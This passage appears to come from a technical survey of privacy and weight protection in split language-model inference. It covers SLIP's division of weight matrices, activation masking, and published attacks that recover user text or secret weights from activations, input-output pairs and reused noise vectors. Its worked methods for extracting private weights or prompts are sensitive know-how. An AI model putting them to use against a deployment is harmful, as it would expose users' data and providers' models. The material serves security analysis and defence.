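Random noise with a variance of 1 reduced recall on the same Qwen3 model to 3%, but it also ruined the model's answers. On the smallest Falcon3 model, the same noise left recall at 68%.

Adding noise to the activations is a weaker defense when the attacker also has gradients. The mildest noise that Qin and colleagues added at the cut roughly doubled LLaMA2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text. The version of BiSR that refined its guess with gradients alone still scored 76%, because the noise does not hide the gradients that the client returns from its final blocks.

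Politis and Pappas tested "secret mixup", in which the client sends a blend of 75% real activation and 25% activation from earlier training data. The attacker recovered at most 1.48% of passages in full, but 83% to 91% of tokens. It recovered only 48% to 66% of names, but at least 94% of numbers. The defence raised perplexity by 27% to 32%. With six client layers, lists of 32 candidates and no gradients, the public copy of the client layers still recovered 86.4% of tokens, close to the trained copy's 87.6%.

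In a second experiment on GPT-2, they rounded activations and gradients to 8 bits. With three layers on the client, a simple decoder did hardly better than always guessing the most common token. But the rounding also ruined the model, whose perplexity was more than 50 times that of a model trained entirely on the client.

Another option is to rotate the activations with a secret key. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) re-examined a system in which the client and server share such a key. The rotation protects the activations from someone who intercepts them, but the server has to undo it before running its layers, so it doesn't hide them from the server.

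The same paper describes how a testing error can make a defence look effective. One earlier experiment compared each activation with the token after the one that produced it, so it measured how well an attacker could predict the next token and gave no evidence that the current token was safe.

### From recovered text to private weights

Politis and Pappas, Qin and colleagues, and Fan and Wang all recover text, but they do not try to recover a private adapter or the weights that fine-tuning changed. Good text recovery is not evidence that an attacker could recover either one. In the one-weight example, the server recovers the token 3 correctly even though its estimate of the client's weight, 2, is wrong.

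The recovered text could nevertheless help a server find the private weights. Once it has identified the token as 3, it can divide the observed activation, 6.3, by 3 and get the private weight, 2.1. Activations alone cannot determine both the inputs and the weights, but the recovered text supplies the inputs. For a single linear layer with a private adapter,

Z − W₀X = BAX

and the server now knows everything on the left. If X has as many independent columns as it has rows, the server can solve for the product BA. It can't determine B and A separately, but it needs only their product.

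Real client layers are nonlinear, so the server would instead have to train an adapter until the public layers reproduced the observed activations. Wrongly recovered tokens would add errors, and during fine-tuning the adapter would change after every batch. Split inference would be easier to attack because the adapter stays fixed and the server can keep collecting traffic. The attack seems plausible, but these papers do not test it.

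*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the theft of adapters, which take up only a few megabytes and may reveal the private data used to train them. But the thief in this scenario has access to the device and copies the file, without needing to infer anything from the traffic at the cut.

### An adapter kept on the user's device

Some systems rely on a private adapter to protect the user's text. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the user's device computes the token embeddings and the cloud runs the decoder layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. The device keeps its LoRA weights, a small "draft module" that guesses the next few tokens, and part of the final layer. Li and colleagues argue that keeping these weights local makes it harder for the cloud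 to reconstruct the user's input. SLIP has the reverse aim of keeping the provider's weights off the device.

The paper's evidence for privacy is a table of what the cloud can see under each of five ways of running the model. It includes no reconstruction attack or attempt to recover the adapter, and it states that the system offers no formal privacy guarantee. The experiments measure speed, traffic and answer quality. The system reduced time per token by up to 46.1% compared with ordinary split inference and chose the same next token as the full cloud model 98.6% of the time.

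The design gives reasons to doubt the protection. On devices without a graphics processor, the device divides the embeddings into blocks and sends them to the cloud, apparently without first passing them through a private layer. If so, a cloud operator with the model's embedding table could look up each token without knowing the secret adapter. The cloud also receives every token of the reply, because the device sends each one back for the next step.

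The private draft module may not stay secret either. The cloud computes the hidden state that the module takes as input, and the device sends the module's guessed tokens to the cloud for checking. Each exchange therefore gives the cloud an input-output pair that it could use to train a copy.

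## SLIP: dividing a language model so that the device never holds the secret part

SLIP is for a company that wants to save on cloud computing by having customers' devices do most of the work of running its language model, but doesn't want customers to have a copy that works on its own. A trusted party, such as a secure cloud server, keeps a small part of the model secret and helps compute every prediction. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim et al., 2024) introduces the method and tests how well a model works without the secret part. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam et al., 2025) supplies formal definitions and proofs.

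SLIP divides individual weight matrices instead of splitting the model at a cut layer, so the device and the trusted party each hold part of the same layer. It is not designed to protect the user's data, since both parties receive the prompt.

### Hiding the largest components

A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, called a singular component, measures how much of the input lies along one direction, v, multiplies that amount by a number σ, and outputs the result along another direction, u. The v directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions. The trusted party keeps the k components with the largest σ, which add up to the secret matrix S. The device gets D, the sum of the rest, so W = S + D. For diag(9, 2, 1), which multiplies three numbers by 9, 2 and 1, hiding the largest component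 leaves the device with diag(0, 2, 1).

Refael and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. In each model, removing fewer than ten components from certain kinds of matrix in a single block raised perplexity from around 10 to the thousands. Skipping whole blocks did the most damage near the start of the model and some damage near the end. They therefore suggest hiding about 50 components of every matrix in the blocks at both ends.

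These results show how badly the model breaks, but not how hard it is to repair.

### What counts as a safe division

Jain and colleagues call a division safe if an attacker with only query access to the full model could build a copy nearly as good as one built by an attacker who also holds D, the device's part. They measure a copy's quality by its average loss. If the original's loss is 2.0, a copy with a loss of 2.2 is a 0.1-approximation. Because the definition depends only on loss, a safe division could still reveal many of the original weights, provided that they don't help anyone build a better model.

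Both attackers may use any method whose running time grows as a polynomial in the number of parameters. This limit is too generous because it allows ordinary training. If a rival could train an equally good model from the full model's answers, a division would count as safe under the definition even if the device held every weight. In a footnote, Jain and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which counts an attack as efficient only if it takes far less computation than retraining. That is closer to what a company cares about, but it means that safety has to be measured.

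Neither paper proves that any language model has a safe division. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that one exists, and their main evidence comes from trying to repair Phi-2 after removing components from it in five different ways. They fine-tuned what was left for ten epochs with LoRA on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Before fine-tuning, every version performed at chance level. Repair became easier as the device received more of the model, but versions that gave the device 92% to 97.5% of the model still resisted repair.

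The attacker in this test is weaker than the one in the definition because it learns from a public dataset, never queries the full model, and ignores information in D.

### What the device's part reveals about the secret part

Refael and colleagues show that hiding a single component is not enough. The missing directions are at right angles to all the others, so the device's owner can calculate them. In the example, the owner can tell from diag(0, 2, 1) that the missing piece acts only on the first number, and only the 9 is left to find. Refael and colleagues conclude that hiding two or more components prevents recovery by linear algebra.

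That is true of the complete matrix S, but an attacker can still work out most of it by the same reasoning. If the trusted party hides two components, the device holds diag(0, 0, 1), and the missing piece must be a 2-by-2 block acting on the first two numbers. A square matrix with k hidden components leaves only k² unknown numbers, or 2,500 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with 50 hidden components. A LoRA adapter with the same number of components would have 409,600 numbers to learn, so the attacker in the fine-tuning test faced a much harder problem than necessary. Rounding D to fewer bits would make the directions harder to recover exactly, and a matrix that isn't square fully reveals them on only one side. Neither paper tests an attack that trains only the unknown block.

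As in PCAT, the attacker would train a replacement for the missing part using the weights it already holds. But SLIP's missing pieces are spread across many layers, which probably makes them harder to learn together.

Repair would be easier still if the company had fine-tuned its secret model from a published checkpoint, because the device's owner could use the checkpoint's components as a first guess at the missing ones. Refael and colleagues had in mind a company protecting a foundation model it had trained itself, and they didn't test an attacker who has another version of the weights.

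Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, use a public checkpoint to attack a related scheme, ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak keeps its secret values in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that the device's owner cannot inspect, and gives the graphics processor disguised weights. It disguises them by rescaling each column of a weight matrix, adding a multiple of one shared vector, and shuffling the columns. With only the disguised weights and the public checkpoint, they recovered at least 99.92% of the original column order. Their reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. They did not attack SLIP, which does not shuffle columns.

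### Why division alone is not enough

Even if D revealed nothing, the trusted party's replies could. Suppose the trusted party returns Sx in the clear for each input x, and the device knows x. Let the secret matrix be

S = [2 1; 0 3],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The device sends (1, 1) and gets back (3, 3). If the first row of S is (a, b), then a + b = 3. It then sends (1, 2) and gets back (4, 6), so a + 2b = 4. Subtracting gives b = 1 and a = 2. The second row works in the same way and gives (0, 3).

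For an n-by-n matrix, the device needs n linearly independent inputs, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Writing the inputs as the columns of X and the replies as the columns of Y gives Y = SX, so

S = YX⁻¹.

With fewer than n input vectors, infinitely many matrices fit. Recovering a layer with input dimension 4,096 would take 4,096 independent vectors, and each token of text supplies one. If the device's owner had already worked out the hidden directions from D, 50 suitable input vectors would be enough.

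Jain and colleagues describe an insecure protocol with this weakness. The trusted party adds its result to the device's, applies the layer's nonlinear function, and sends back the layer's output. If the function is invertible, the device can undo it and subtract its own result, Dx, to get the trusted party's result, Sx. With a ReLU, only positive outputs give equations for S, so the attack needs more inputs.

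### Masking the activations

SLIP's remedy is to mask the activations, as the two-server protocols against hijacking do. Let a be the input to a layer.

1. In advance, the trusted party picks a random mask vector r and computes c = Dr.
2. During inference, it sends the device a + r, and computes Sa itself.
3. The device returns D(a + r).
4. The trusted party subtracts c, which leaves Da. It adds Sa, applies the nonlinear function and has the input to the next layer.

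All the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Suppose the prime is 101, the activation is 6, the mask is 98, the device's weight is 5 and the secret weight is 2. The device receives 6 + 98 = 104, which wraps around to 3, and returns 5 × 3 = 15. The trusted party had already prepared c = 5 × 98 = 490, which wraps around to 86. It calculates 15 − 86 = −71, which wraps around to 30, the correct value of 5 × 6. It then adds the secret weight's share, 2 × 6 = 12, to get 42.

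The device saw only the number 3. Every activation from 0 to 100 could have produced it, each with exactly one mask, so the message contains no information about the activation.

The security proof extends this argument to the whole network. During one prediction, the device sees the input, its own weights, one masked vector for each layer and the final output. Nobody could distinguish the masked vectors from random numbers that the device generated itself, so the device learns nothing from the protocol beyond the input, the output and the weights it already had. This holds however much computing power the device has, provided that the masks are truly random and the trusted party uses each one once. In practice a pseudorandom generator would produce the masks, and the guarantee would then hold only against attackers with realistic computing power.

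That proof covers an honest-but-curious device. A dishonest one could add a vector of its choice to its reply, shifting the layer's result, and watch how the final output changed. This would let it query the middle of the network, which ordinary users cannot do. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues have the trusted party secretly pick a random matrix Z, compute V = ZD in advance, and test whether Z times the device's reply equals V times the vector it sent. With a 31-bit prime, 224 layers and a single row in Z, the chance of missing a wrong reply is about one in ten million, and each extra row divides it by another two billion. The theorem mistakenly applies this limit to the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but if a device always cheats, every accepted answer could be wrong. The argument actually limits the chance of accepting a wrong answer.

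### What the device still receives

Masking doesn't hide the final output. If the model had only one layer, the output would be Wx, and the device could solve for W as before. In a deep model the calculation is much harder, but the device's owner can still train a substitute to reproduce the model's answers. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent this, and describe it as a long-term research challenge. They claim only that no other kind of attack remains if the division is safe. That assumption matters because the device's owner could use the same answers to fit the unknown blocks in each matrix.

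The full protocol in the 2024 paper also reveals more than the final output. It divides only some layers and leaves the rest entirely to the device. Whenever an undivided layer follows a divided one, the trusted party sends the device the exact activations it needs to continue. The device would know both the input and the output of a single divided layer between two undivided ones, as in the insecure protocol. Dividing consecutive whole blocks is safer, but the device still gets exact input-output pairs for each run of blocks and can attack each run separately.

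The 2024 proof doesn't cover these messages, because it replaces everything the trusted party sends during the computation with random vectors. Jain and colleagues' protocol avoids the problem by dividing and masking every layer. Their theorems apply to fully connected networks, though they say the method suits any linear step followed by a nonlinear one. Refael and colleagues give a separate two-step version for the attention layers of language models.

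### Accuracy and speed

Refael and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. This follows from the algebra because the masks cancel exactly, provided that converting weights and activations to whole numbers loses nothing important. Their experiments test incomplete models and don't run the protocol on a language model.

The reported latency of 222 milliseconds is also a calculation. It treats LLaMA2 as 224 fully connected layers, 70 of them divided, and assumes that the model processes 32 tokens at once. The device's computation takes 150 milliseconds, data transfer takes 71, and the cloud's computation takes less than 1.

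The transfer figure is far too low. It includes the 35-millisecond network delay once, but each of the 70 divided layers needs its own exchange, for a total delay of 2.45 seconds. The paper's formula also gives 18.5 million transferred values, while its results table lists 1.85 million. At 4 bytes each and the stated 25 megabytes per second, 18.5 million values take almost 3 seconds. The corrected total is about 5.6 seconds, 25 times the published one. Generating later tokens one at a time would require less data but just as many exchanges. Handling several matrices in one exchange would help, as would a trusted processor inside the device, which Refael and colleagues suggest for slow networks.

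SLIP also reports that the cloud does only 1.5% of the computation. This figure leaves out the work of preparing masks, as does the formal definition of efficiency. Computing c = Dr takes as much work as the multiplication that the trusted party hands to the device. For 70 of 224 equal layers, this adds another 31% of the full model's computation. The trusted party can do this work when computing is cheap, but can't avoid it if every mask is new. It must also store the prepared vectors, which at 4 bytes per number take up about 1.15 megabytes per token, or more than a terabyte for a million tokens.

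### Reusing the masks

Preparing a small set of masks and combining them differently each time would save this work, but Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that it destroys the protection. They studied systems in which a trusted execution environment adds noise to data before an untrusted graphics processor works on it.

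Every combination of the ten prepared noise vectors, however random the proportions, lies in the same ten-dimensional space, while real activations have thousands of dimensions. An attacker who has seen enough messages can identify this space and filter it out, which removes the noise and leaves most of the activation. Combining a random selection of the prepared vectors each time, or preparing more of them, only slowed the attack.

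In simulations of a system that protects weights, Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer in about 6 minutes, and of one layer in a 405-billion-parameter model in about 101 minutes. The reconstructed 8B model scored the same as the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The shortcut is tempting because it is much faster. With it, the first token took 3.6 seconds to appear, compared with 187 seconds when the trusted hardware computed fresh noise. *SLIM*, a 2026 proposal for protecting models on untrusted devices, likewise describes secure schemes as slow, because they need frequent exchanges with the trusted hardware, and fast schemes as insecure.

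Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems that mask data, hand the computation to another party and then remove the mask, but they did not attack it. There seems to be no published attack on SLIP and no independent test of it.

SLIP's masks could have the same flaw, depending on how a company produces them. The protocol in both papers avoids it by calling for a new random mask for each layer and prediction. Saini and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, in which a trusted server supplies noise that the system uses only once. However, the latency calculation in the 2024 paper builds each mask from 50 sampled noise vectors, and Refael and colleagues don't say whether these come from a fixed set. One new random vector would be a perfect mask, so combining 50 makes sense mainly as a way to reuse vectors whose products with D are already available. A fixed set of 50 would confine the masks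 to 50 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. The proof would also fail with a larger set if each mask still combined only 50 vectors, because most of the possible masks could never occur.

The simplest failure is using the same mask twice. In the earlier example, activations of 6 and 10 with the mask 98 produce the messages 3 and 7. The device doesn't know either activation, but it knows that they differ by 4. Enough such differences between a layer's inputs, and between its outputs, would again give the device the equations that masking was meant to remove.

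*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system that reverses SLIP's roles and has a similar weakness. The cloud holds all the weights, and a protected virtual machine under the client's control masks the activations to hide the user's text. The virtual machine builds its masks from a fixed set of base vectors, which the cloud has already multiplied by the weights. The strongest of three existing text-recovery attacks recovered only 1.34% of prompt tokens on average. But the cloud knows the base vectors, so it wouldn't even have to work out which dimensions to filter out.

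Huang and colleagues argue that the client can't recover the weights because there are fewer base vectors than a weight matrix has rows, which leaves infinitely many solutions. This is the worked example in reverse. But their count omits the tokens. For each token, the virtual machine holds the exact input and output of every weight matrix, which gives another equation. The client can't collect these equations only because the provider controls which software the virtual machine can run.

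### A different adversary from split learning's

SLIP's proofs assume an attacker who starts with more information than a split-learning server has. This attacker, the device's owner, knows the prompt, the architecture and most of the weights, so they don't face the ambiguity between inputs and weights that hinders such a server. Shabbir and colleagues observe that many split-learning attacks depend on partial access to the model or on data closely matched to the victim's. SLIP's attacker already has partial access. The secret weights are also fixed, as in ordinary split inference.

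However, SLIP's attacker gets no gradients, and the proofs don't cover gradient queries. Masking would also be awkward in training because the vector c = Dr is correct for only one version of D. If training changed D after every batch, the trusted party would have to recompute its prepared vectors each time.
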